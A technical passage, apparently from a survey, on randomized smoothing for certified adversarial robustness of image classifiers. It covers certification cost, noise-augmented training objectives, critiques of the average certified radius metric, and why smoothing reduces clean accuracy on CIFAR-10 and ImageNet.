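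The certificate describes g, but a working system has to run PREDICT. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer but can bring the vote close to a tie. In the "horse" example, a perturbation of length 1.1 may leave "horse" with only 54% of the votes, and PREDICT with 100 copies would then abstain more than 99% of the time. A perturbation no longer than about 0.72 is sure to leave "horse" with at least 80% of the votes, which is nearly always enough for an answer from 100 copies. An operator who needs PREDICT to give an answer, and not just to avoid a wrong one, should use this smaller radius or take more copies.

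### Abstentions and the one-half rule

Accuracy figures count abstentions as errors, so part of the measured loss can come from the size of the poll. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found the following for PREDICT:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Using a hundred times as many copies reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points but increased correct answers by only 4 points, because most close votes were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong.

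CERTIFY also abstains when the leading class lacks a clear majority. The smoothed classifier g is correct whenever the right class gets more votes than any other, but CERTIFY uses the short radius formula, which requires p_low to be above one half, and that takes about 50.5% of 100,000 votes. If the leading class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, PREDICT returns the leading class while CERTIFY abstains. A program that used the full formula and bounded each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes separately, with a tenth of α for each bound, would certify a radius of about 0.17 for this vote at σ = 0.5.

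The rule affects published clean accuracies because Cohen and colleagues took theirs from CERTIFY at radius zero. For the ImageNet classifier in the table, that figure is 67%, two points below PREDICT's best. The difference is in the expected direction, but a sample of 500 photographs is too small to measure it well. On CIFAR-10, the 47% clean accuracy at σ = 1.00 probably also slightly underestimates how often g is right, since heavy noise splits the vote more often.

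### Computing cost

In 2019, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card, and one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At those speeds, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours for each noise level, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes more than 1,500 hours. Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

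The simplest way to save computation is to run CERTIFY on fewer noisy copies of the input. When 99% of the votes agree, 1,000 copies give 86% of the radius that 100,000 give, with a hundredth of the computation. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derived general rules for this trade-off and concluded that the number of copies can be cut by a factor of a hundred to a thousand with little loss. The guarantee is unchanged, but the largest radius that can be certified is smaller, so the loss is larger when votes are nearly unanimous.

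They also extended the vote to models that answer questions about images in text. A second model, the judge, sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". Their proof holds for a judge that errs less than half the time, but it assumes errors are equally common in both directions. If the judge mislabelled 20% of harmful answers and no harmless ones, a true harmless share of 45% would look like 56%, and the system could certify the wrong class.

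Often we only need to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r, that is, whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ). A few hundred votes may be enough to decide, but checking an ordinary confidence interval after every vote and stopping once it gives an answer makes errors more likely, because each check is another chance for the interval to be wrong. Voráček used confidence sequences, which provide an interval after every vote and keep the probability that any of them is wrong to at most α. One construction updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, … votes and allows the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), which sums to α over all updates.

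A second construction imagines a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α, so if the gambler does this, p can be rejected at significance level α. On CIFAR-10, this method needed on average 531 copies at radius 0.5 and 2,169 at radius 1.25, and took 0.05 and 0.17 seconds respectively. The guarantee is as strong as CERTIFY's and needs no new assumption. However, the method gives only a yes or no at one radius, and images close to the threshold can still take very many votes.

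### Guarantees on average over images

Some newer methods use far fewer network runs per image by learning from other images. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. Its predictions can be too high, so they measured the excess by polling a separate set of calibration images. They then subtracted a fixed margin from every later prediction, large enough to cover all but a chosen fraction of the calibration errors. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and the compute saved exceeded the compute used for training after about 100,000 images.

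The failure probability now refers to a random draw of calibration images and a new image from the same source. Failures may be much more common for some kinds of image than on average. The proof does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered, because it does not come from that source. The second network is an ordinary one with no guarantee for its answers on altered images. The method can therefore estimate how robust g is around clean images, but it does not by itself protect a system that answers with the second network.

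The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* do cover altered images. The system gets its answer from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, then runs the network on one more copy and approves the answer if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. Only images that fail the full certificate can cause a false approval, so the threshold must be high enough that few of them are approved. An attack can raise the approval rate, but the Gaussian theorem limits the increase. To keep false approvals to at most 5% under attacks of size 0.14 at σ = 0.5, the developer must keep the rate on the calibration images below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%.

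The remaining guarantee is marginal, meaning that on average over future images, at most 5% have an answer that an attack has changed and the proxy still approves. It requires the clean originals to resemble the calibration images, and it does not apply to any particular image or class. Because the 5% is a share of all images, a system that approves 56% of them could stay within the limit with 9% of its approvals false.

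On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy reached 48.5% certified accuracy with 51 network runs per image, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000. At radius 0.5, the accuracies were 28.0% and 47.6%. At 0.75, the permitted calibration rate falls below 0.1%, which 500 images are too few to establish even if none fails. Using the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image recovers the lost certificates, but at radius 0.14 it still takes 829 runs per image on average, and the guarantee remains marginal.

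### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) is named after the Laplace bridge, a formula that converts a Gaussian distribution over a network's raw class scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The main experiments use Gaussian noise, and Laplace noise appears only in a side experiment on ℓ1 attacks.

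The method approximates the network as linear, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the scores. It converts this into a Dirichlet distribution and draws 100,000 samples from that instead of running the network on noisy copies. It then applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the winning class's share of the samples and computes the radius with the usual formula. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, it cut the time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

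The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The supporting theorem limits this difference when the scores vary little under noise, but the limit depends on a constant that nobody has computed. The radius does not account for the difference. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

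The paper's own results show how inaccurate the approximation can be. For a network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the paper reports 85.4% clean accuracy and 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with the new method. Ordinary sampling of a network trained the same way gives 8.4% and 0.8%. A radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to have at least 84% of the votes, and 100,000 real votes would reveal a majority that large. If both results describe the same network, as the training details imply, the certificates are false for at least 72% of the test images. The 85.4% is therefore not evidence that smoothing can preserve clean accuracy without training on noise.

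## Training on noisy images

The Gaussian theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images makes almost no correct predictions to certify once noise is added. In the test at σ = 0.5 described above, such a network's vote was right on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than guessing. Networks trained on noisy images are right on about two-thirds of images at the same noise level.

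### Why a clean-trained network fails

Practically no noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are close to the original, even though the Gaussian density peaks there, because the noise changes all 3,072 colour values. At σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 27.7, and nearly every draw is within 1.1 of that figure. By comparison, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically only about 20 apart. The noise also pushes roughly a third or more of the colour values below 0 or above 1, outside the range of any photograph.

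Cohen and colleagues note that clean and noisy images have virtually no overlap at noise levels like this, so training only on clean images does not constrain how the network classifies noisy copies.

### The training loop and what it optimizes

Noise-augmented training adds one step to ordinary training, the second in this list:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise at level σ to every colour value.
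3. Run the network on the noisy images and compute the cross-entropy loss for each, −log F_c(x + ε), where F_c is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class c.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and go on to the next batch.

A typical run on CIFAR-10 goes through the training set 150 times, so the network is trained on each image with at least 150 different draws of noise. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before standardizing the colour values, which keeps σ and the certified radius in the units of the original image.

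A certificate needs the correct class to win a large share of the vote. The natural aim is therefore to maximize, summed over the training images,

log P(f(x + ε) = c).

Gradient methods cannot do this directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every vote as it was. Cohen and colleagues replaced the vote with the probability F_c, which changes smoothly. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives

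log E[F_c(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F_c(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so reducing the loss raises a floor under the left-hand side.

Replacing votes with probabilities is an approximation, but the average loss also sets a strict upper bound on the share of wrong votes. Whenever the network misclassifies a noisy copy, F_c is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The share of misclassified copies therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss over an image's noisy copies is 0.069, the correct class has at least 90% of the votes and the certified radius is at least 1.28σ.

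The lower bound from Jensen's inequality can be far too low. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest. The logarithm of the average probability is −0.12, but the bound, which is the average of the logarithms, is −0.70. Almost all of the loss comes from a tenth of the copies, even though the correct class wins the vote. The improved objectives below differ largely in how they treat such copies.

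The theorem does not require the training noise to match the noise used for certification. But when Cohen and colleagues fixed the certification noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise, certified accuracy was highest when the two matched. Training with too little noise seemed to lower it more than training with too much.

### Does noisy training always help?

In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Ambar Pal and Jeremias Sulam proved that training on noisy inputs does not always reduce the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs, at least for an idealized learner and two classes. After clean training, their learner gives every point in a bounded domain its more probable label. After noisy training, it gives each point the label that is more probable once the noise has averaged the labels around that point, and smoothing then averages a second time.

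When the regions of one class are balls that lie further apart than the noise can reach, any amount of training noise gives a strictly higher error than none. Because a ball's surface is curved, less than half of the noise around a point on the surface lands inside the ball, so averaging over the noise moves the boundary inwards. Noisy training shrinks each ball in this way, and smoothing then shrinks it again.

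Pal and Sulam also bounded the added error for distributions of any shape. Their bound uses a ball that fits inside each region, with its radius reduced by roughly the typical length of the training noise plus that of the smoothing noise. The added error is at most the share of the data outside these shrunken balls. The bound grows with both noise levels, but it is uninformative for photographs. On CIFAR-10 it allows an added error of 100%, because no ball inside the cube of valid images has a radius above 0.5, while noise at σ = 0.12 already has a length of about 6.7.

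Noisy training can help when regions of the same class lie close together. Pal and Sulam show this with inputs on a line. In an example that fits their construction, class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, and everything else is class 0. The data are spread evenly between 0 and 2.2, and the smoothing noise is uniform over a window of width 4.2.

- **Clean training.** Class 1 fills at most 2/4.2, or 48%, of any window, so the smoothed classifier always answers 0. It is right only in the gap, on 9% of the data.
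- **Training noise of width 0.5.** Around every point in the gap, 60% of the noise lands in class 1, so the learner fills the gap in. Class 1 now takes up to 2.2/4.2, or 52%, of a window. The smoothed classifier answers 1 throughout the data and is right on 91%.

If the gap is 0.3 wide instead of 0.2, the same training noise no longer fills it, and the benefit disappears.

These results are consistent with the usual practice of training on noise. Real networks are trained on noise mainly because they can't label noisy images reliably after clean training, whereas the idealized learner can. In Pal and Sulam's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with some noise always gave a lower error than training with none. They conclude that real images probably resemble the closely packed case, but the networks' need for training on noisy images would explain the result equally well.

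In Pal and Sulam's experiments, the training noise that gave the best clean accuracy was often different from the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues found that matching the two worked best, but they measured certified accuracy.

### Four improved objectives

Training with cross-entropy on noisy images encourages correct votes but does not explicitly optimize for a large certified radius. Four later methods are designed to increase this radius. Each draws M noisy copies x + ε₁, …, x + ε_M of a training image. F̄_c denotes the average probability that the network gives to class c on these copies.

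**SmoothAdv** is the adversarial training that Salman and colleagues proposed in 2019. Before each update, it searches for the nearby image that does the most damage to the smoothed classifier:

x* = the x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r that maximizes −log( (1/M) Σᵢ F_c(x′ + εᵢ) ).

The network then trains on noisy copies of x*. The attack takes the average before the logarithm, so it targets the whole vote rather than the worst copies.

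**MACER**, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2020, needs no attack. It adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger soft version of the certified radius,

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(F̄_c) − Φ⁻¹(F̄_b)),

where b is the strongest rival class. Averages of probabilities have gradients, unlike counts of votes.

**Consistency regularization** (Jeong and Shin, 2020) adds a penalty on disagreement between noisy copies:

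loss = average cross-entropy + λ · (spread of the class probabilities across the M copies).

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues' earlier penalty compared predictions on noisy copies of an image with the prediction on the clean original, but the vote uses only noisy copies.

**CAT-RS** stands for confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, reasoned that some noisy copies are so degraded that learning them amounts to memorizing noise. Their method first estimates the correct class's vote share, p̂, from M = 4 copies. It then draws a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, raising K to 1 if it is 0, and trains only on the K copies with the smallest losses:

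L_low = (1/M) · (sum of the K smallest cross-entropy losses).

If the network gets two of the four copies right, it trains on about two of them on average and ignores the rest. Images on which K equals M receive an additional, harder loss:

L_high = the maximum of KL(F(x + ε′ᵢ), ŷ) over all copies i and all ε′ᵢ with ‖ε′ᵢ − εᵢ‖₂ ≤ r.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The target ŷ holds the class probabilities from a second network, which ordinary noisy training has produced in advance. The search changes the noise instead of the image, because an image with nearly unanimous votes seldom meets a harmful draw by chance. The full loss is

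L = L_low + λ · L_high if K = M, and L = L_low otherwise.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 110-layer network. The table below shows the results at σ = 0.5. The top row comes from Jeong and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
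| Plain noise, one copy per image | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Plain noise, four copies | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

Compared with plain training on four noisy copies of each image, the improved objectives raise certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 10 to 15 percentage points and lower clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. A weaker baseline can hide the loss in clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, Jeong and colleagues list MACER at 79.5% clean accuracy and plain training at 76.6%, so MACER appears to improve both accuracy and robustness. Plain training on four copies, however, reaches 81.3%.

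CAT-RS does not always have lower clean accuracy than plain training. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, both had 43.6% clean accuracy. At radius 1.0, CAT-RS had a certified accuracy of 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for plain training, but 500 test photographs are too few to establish so small a difference. Jeong and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 images degraded by fog, blur and other common defects. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS classified 70.1% of them correctly on average, compared with 64.4% for plain training.

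### Average certified radius

Since 2020, researchers have often ranked training methods by a single number, the average certified radius (ACR):

ACR = (R₁ + … + R_n)/n,

where Rᵢ is the certified radius of test image i, or zero if the classifier gets the image wrong. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers on smoothing. Ten of them customized the base network and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten rested the claim on ACR alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

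The trouble is that Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1. Take a test set of two images, one easy and one hard:

| | Correct votes, easy image | Correct votes, hard image | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99% | 60% | 1.29σ |
| Better on the easy image | 99.9% | 60% | 1.67σ |
| Better on the hard image | 99% | 84.5% | 1.67σ |
| Better on the easy image, wrong on the hard one | 99.9% | under 50% | 1.55σ |

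An extra 0.9% of the votes on the easy image raises the score as much as an extra 24.5% on the hard one. The classifier in the bottom row gets one of the two images wrong but still scores higher than the original, which gets both right.

A classifier that ignores its input can have a high average certified radius (ACR). With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, a classifier that always answers "horse" has a certified radius of 3.81σ on the tenth of CIFAR-10 images that show horses and zero on the rest. At σ = 2.25 its ACR is 0.86, higher than that of any trained network in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which went up to σ = 1.0.

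The ranking can also depend on the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, and the other gets 90% of the votes right on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 or 200 copies, but the lower ACR with 100.

### What the improved methods do to hard images

To see whether this bias had affected real training methods, Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of vote shares on the CIFAR-10 test images. The improved methods had more images near a share of 1 than plain noisy training did, and also more near 0. They also measured how strongly each kind of image affects the weights during training, using the length of its gradient at σ = 0.5. The gradients for easy images (those with a vote share above one half) were 0.45 times as long as those for difficult images under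 plain noisy training, and 4.28 times as long under CAT-RS.

They then tried to reproduce the progress in ACR by favouring easy images openly, with three changes to plain training:

- After 60 or 70 passes through the data, discard every training image whose vote share is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
- Show the network the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius.
- Rotate each noise vector, keeping its length, until the network makes a mistake or a few steps have passed. The rotated noise has the same Gaussian density as the original.

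With all three changes, the ACR was 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 1.0, the method discarded 42% of the training images. On ImageNet, it recovered 85% to 97% of the ACR gain that the best earlier methods had made over plain training.

Their tests of the separate changes suggest that neglecting hard images is not the main source of the lost accuracy at moderate noise. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with four noisy copies per image throughout:

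| Training method | ACR | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% |
| The same with rotated noise | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

Discarding and reweighting left clean accuracy almost unchanged and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by nearly nine points. Clean accuracy fell only when training also used rotated noise. The same happened at σ = 0.25. But at σ = 1.0, discarding and reweighting lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 48.8%.

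Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using ACR. If the number of noisy copies and the failure probability are fixed, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ. Otherwise, they propose publishing the whole distribution of vote shares, measured with 100,000 noisy copies per image.

Anyone can convert that distribution into certified accuracy under different settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of about 0.81. The network reached that share on 31.6% of the test images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

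By this standard, one model is better than another only if, at every threshold between 0.5 and 1, more of its images have a vote share above that threshold. Many pairs of models therefore can't be ranked. At all three noise levels, plain noisy training has the most images above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65, and the improved methods lead at higher thresholds.

### The best current results, and ensembles

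These are the highest certified accuracies in Sun and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, for single networks without a separate model to remove the noise. All of them come from versions of their own method:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | σ | Clean accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.7% | 0.25 | 81.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.3% | 0.25 | 76.6% |
| 1.0 | 38.9% | 0.5 | 59.3% |
| 1.5 | 29.1% | 0.5 | 56.1% |
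| 2.0 | 20.6% | 1.0 | 42.0% |

In a side experiment, a different threshold for discarding images gave a slightly higher 39.4% at radius 1.0. At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' best figure in 2019 was 43%, and better training has since added about 16 points with the same theorem and network size.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy. The Gaussian theorem still applies, because it allows any base classifier. If five networks each misclassify 20% of the noisy copies in a two-class problem and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 5.8% of the copies, and the certified radius rises from 0.84σ to 1.57σ. Real networks tend to fail on the same copies, so the gain is smaller.

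To make the networks in an ensemble differ more, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained each of five networks at its own noise level, up to 50% above or below a base value. Each network learned from another network's class probabilities instead of hard labels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a single-network baseline had 64% clean accuracy and 15% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The ensemble with varied noise reached 68% and 23%. An ensemble that trained all five networks at the same noise level and combined their outputs by a different rule reached 70% and 25%. Varying the noise helped mainly at σ = 1.0, where certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 20%, compared with 15% or 16% for the ensembles without it.

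These ensembles are more accurate on clean images than CAT-RS but fall well below its 38.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. They do about as well as the single network that Sun and colleagues trained on four noisy copies per image, which had 68.7% clean accuracy and 23.7% certified accuracy. Sadig and colleagues compared their method only with networks and ensembles that had plain noisy training, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would improve networks trained with the stronger objectives. An ensemble also needs more computation for every vote. Sadig and colleagues' five networks took about 165 seconds on 10,000 images, while a single network took 33.

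## How much clean accuracy is lost, and why

The loss of clean accuracy is the difference in accuracy between an ordinary network trained without noise and a smoothed classifier built on a network of the same design, with both tested on the same unaltered images.

The base classifier's accuracy on noisy images can be higher or lower than the smoothed classifier's accuracy. In a two-class problem, if the base classifier correctly labels 60% of the noisy copies of every image, the majority vote is always correct and the smoothed classifier is 100% accurate. If the base classifier instead correctly labels all the copies of half the images and 40% of the copies of the rest, its accuracy on noisy images rises to 70%, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

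### The loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues published the figures that later work usually starts from, but they gave no clean accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, tested that network class by class. It got 78% of images right in its worst class, 91% in the median class and 96% in its best. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall accuracy must be close to 90%. The full CIFAR-10 results, with the loss measured from 90%, are:

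| σ | Clean | Loss (points) | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 7 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 13 | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 24 | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 43 | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit that 100,000 noisy copies place on the radius, which is 3.81σ.

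Certified accuracy falls more slowly along the rows with larger σ. The share of correctly classified images with a certified radius of at least 0.5 is 55% at σ = 0.25, 65% at σ = 0.50 and 72% at σ = 1.00. More noise reduces the number of correct answers but makes the remaining ones more robust.

At radius 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 adds one point of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. At radius 1.0, raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 adds no certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 19 points. A developer who picks the noise level with the highest certified accuracy at one radius may therefore lose a lot of clean accuracy for almost no benefit.

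The measured loss also depends on the baseline. The undefended network in the PixelDP experiments was wider and reached 95.5%. Measured against it, every loss in the table would be more than five points larger.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found:

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
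| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

(A summary table in their paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.90.)

The network trained without noise had 78% accuracy on the median ImageNet class, so the loss is roughly 10, 20 and 35 points at the three noise levels. These figures are less certain than those for CIFAR-10 because they were measured on 500 photographs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists clean accuracies of 70%, 62% and 50% for the same method on ImageNet, three to six points higher than the original figures. Its CIFAR-10 figures of 77%, 65% and 45% are within two points of the originals.

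A CIFAR-10 network trained without noise had a clean accuracy of only 9% to 16% after smoothing. At σ = 0.50, an ordinary network loses roughly 80 of its 90 points when smoothed. Training with noise recovers about 55 of them, leaving the 24-point loss shown in the table.

### Why noise alone does not explain the loss

Suppose the only images are one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, equally common and a distance D apart. The best way to classify a noisy copy is to choose the nearer photograph, whatever the noise level σ. This rule has a flat boundary halfway between the two photographs, and smoothing a flat boundary changes none of the answers. Clean accuracy is therefore 100% at every σ, and the certified radius is D/2, the largest possible.

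Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart. At σ = 1.00, the chance that a noisy copy of one is closer to the other is Φ(−10), less than one in 10²². The noise looks overwhelming to a person, but a program that has both originals can compare the noisy copy with each across all 3,072 colour values, which largely averages out the noise.

A real classifier has to label photographs it has never seen, so it cannot compare a noisy copy with the original and has to rely on features that photographs of a class share. The shape of the regions it assigns to each class then matters.

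### How smoothing shrinks a class

Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier assigns one class to the interval from −t to t and another class to everything else. At the centre of the interval, the inner class's share of the votes is 2Φ(t/σ) − 1. This falls to one half when t/σ = Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the inner class once σ exceeds about 1.48t.

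Most of the shrinking happens shortly before that point. The smoothed classifier still gives the inner class 93% of its original interval at σ = t and 67% at σ = 1.3t, but none of it at σ = 1.48t. A small increase in noise can therefore eliminate a class that still had most of its interval.

With many dimensions, much weaker noise is enough. Let the inner class occupy a ball of radius t in d dimensions. Nearly every noisy copy of the centre lies about σ√d away from it, so the class disappears near σ = t/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, and a ball of radius 10 disappears at about σ = 0.18. Before it disappears, the ball shrinks to a radius of about

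√(t² − σ²d),

because noise that is nearly perpendicular to the direction from the centre adds σ²d to the squared distance. A ball of radius 20 shrinks to 18.9 at σ = 0.12 and 14.4 at σ = 0.25, and it is gone at σ = 0.36.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that any bounded decision region shrinks under enough noise and eventually disappears. They showed that with c classes, a ball of radius t in d dimensions is gone by the time the noise level σ reaches t√(c/d). In high dimensions with many classes, the ball disappears well before this limit. The inner class's share of the votes at the centre drops from nearly all to nearly none within a few percent of σ = t/√d, so the number of classes hardly affects when the ball disappears.

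Unbounded regions can shrink too. Mohapatra and colleagues studied cones and proved that the tip retreats in proportion to σ. With two classes, a point on the axis must be about σ√d/tan θ inside the cone to keep half the votes, where θ is the angle between the axis and the side. At θ = 45° on CIFAR-10, the tip retreats by about 55σ. Even at θ = 89°, one degree short of a flat boundary, it retreats by almost a full σ, because the boundary curves slightly in thousands of directions at once.

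These results describe how smoothing affects a fixed base classifier, but training with noise changes that classifier. Every valid CIFAR-10 image lies within an ℓ2 distance of 27.7 from a uniform mid-grey image. If a class's region lay entirely inside that ball, smoothing would eliminate it near σ = 0.5, and by Mohapatra and colleagues' bound, no image could be certified as that class above σ = 0.71. Yet Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 47% of test images correctly at σ = 1.00 and certified many of them. The class regions of a noise-trained network must therefore extend far beyond the valid images, presumably because the noisy images it was trained on did too.

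### What training on noise can recover

A three-point example shows that training on noise can repair a shrinking class but can also overcorrect. Half of the data lie at 0 and belong to class A. The other half belong to class B, split equally between −1 and 1. A natural classifier trained on clean data assigns everything between −0.5 and 0.5 to class A. By the interval formula, the smoothed classifier never predicts class A once σ exceeds 0.74.

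The obvious remedy is to make the interval wider, and an ideal learner trained on noisy data does so. It assigns each point to the class that is more likely to have produced a noisy copy there. At σ = 1, this gives class A everything between −1.09 and 1.09, which turns out to be too much:

| Half-width of class A's interval | Accuracy on noisy copies | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (clean training) | 57.1% | 50% (class A lost) |
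| 0.80 | 59.6% | 100% |
| 1.09 (noise training) | 60.3% | 50% (class B lost) |

Training on noise produces the classifier with the highest accuracy on individual noisy copies. The classifier with a half-width of 0.80 is slightly less accurate on those copies, but its majority vote is correct at all three points. Training on noise still helps at somewhat lower noise levels, because the first class is then lost at a σ of about 0.95 instead of 0.74.

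Mohapatra and colleagues proved a similar result for another arrangement of two equally common classes on a line. As the noise grows, the noise-trained classifier's region for one class expands in proportion to σ², until it covers most of the other class's data. They argue that noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes the most, which partly offsets the shrinking at low noise but makes those regions spread over other classes' data at high noise.

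The table also shows that the vote can be right even when a single noisy copy contains little information. For any finite set of distinct images and any σ, some base classifier, possibly a randomized one, has a vote that is right on every image, because no Gaussian density is a weighted sum of finitely many others with the same σ and different centres. But the winning margins may be far too small to detect by sampling, and nobody has a training method that would find such a classifier or make it work on new images.

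### Some classes lose much more than others

An average loss of 24 points can mean that every class becomes somewhat less accurate or that a few become nearly useless. To find out, Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise, smoothed them at the same σ and recorded the accuracy of the worst and best classes:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap (points) | Mean certified radius of correct answers |
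|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 78% | 96% | 18 | – |
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 26 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 34 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 40 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 52 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 48 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 40 | 1.80 |

In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00. The best class was automobiles (92%) at the lower noise level and ships (68%) at the higher one. The gap between the best and worst classes narrows again above σ = 1.00 only because accuracy on the worst class is near zero and can't fall much further.

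Someone might still choose a high noise level because the answers that remain correct become steadily more robust as noise increases (last column). But the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as zero, peaks at 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and falls to 0.32 at σ = 3.00.

Without noise training, smoothing can make accuracy very uneven across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on clean images. At σ = 0.12, one CIFAR-10 class had 100% accuracy and another had 0%. At σ = 0.50, one class had 98% and at least eight of the ten had 0%, evidently because the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label. Noise training removes most of this imbalance at low σ, which fits the idea that it enlarges the decision regions that smoothing shrinks.

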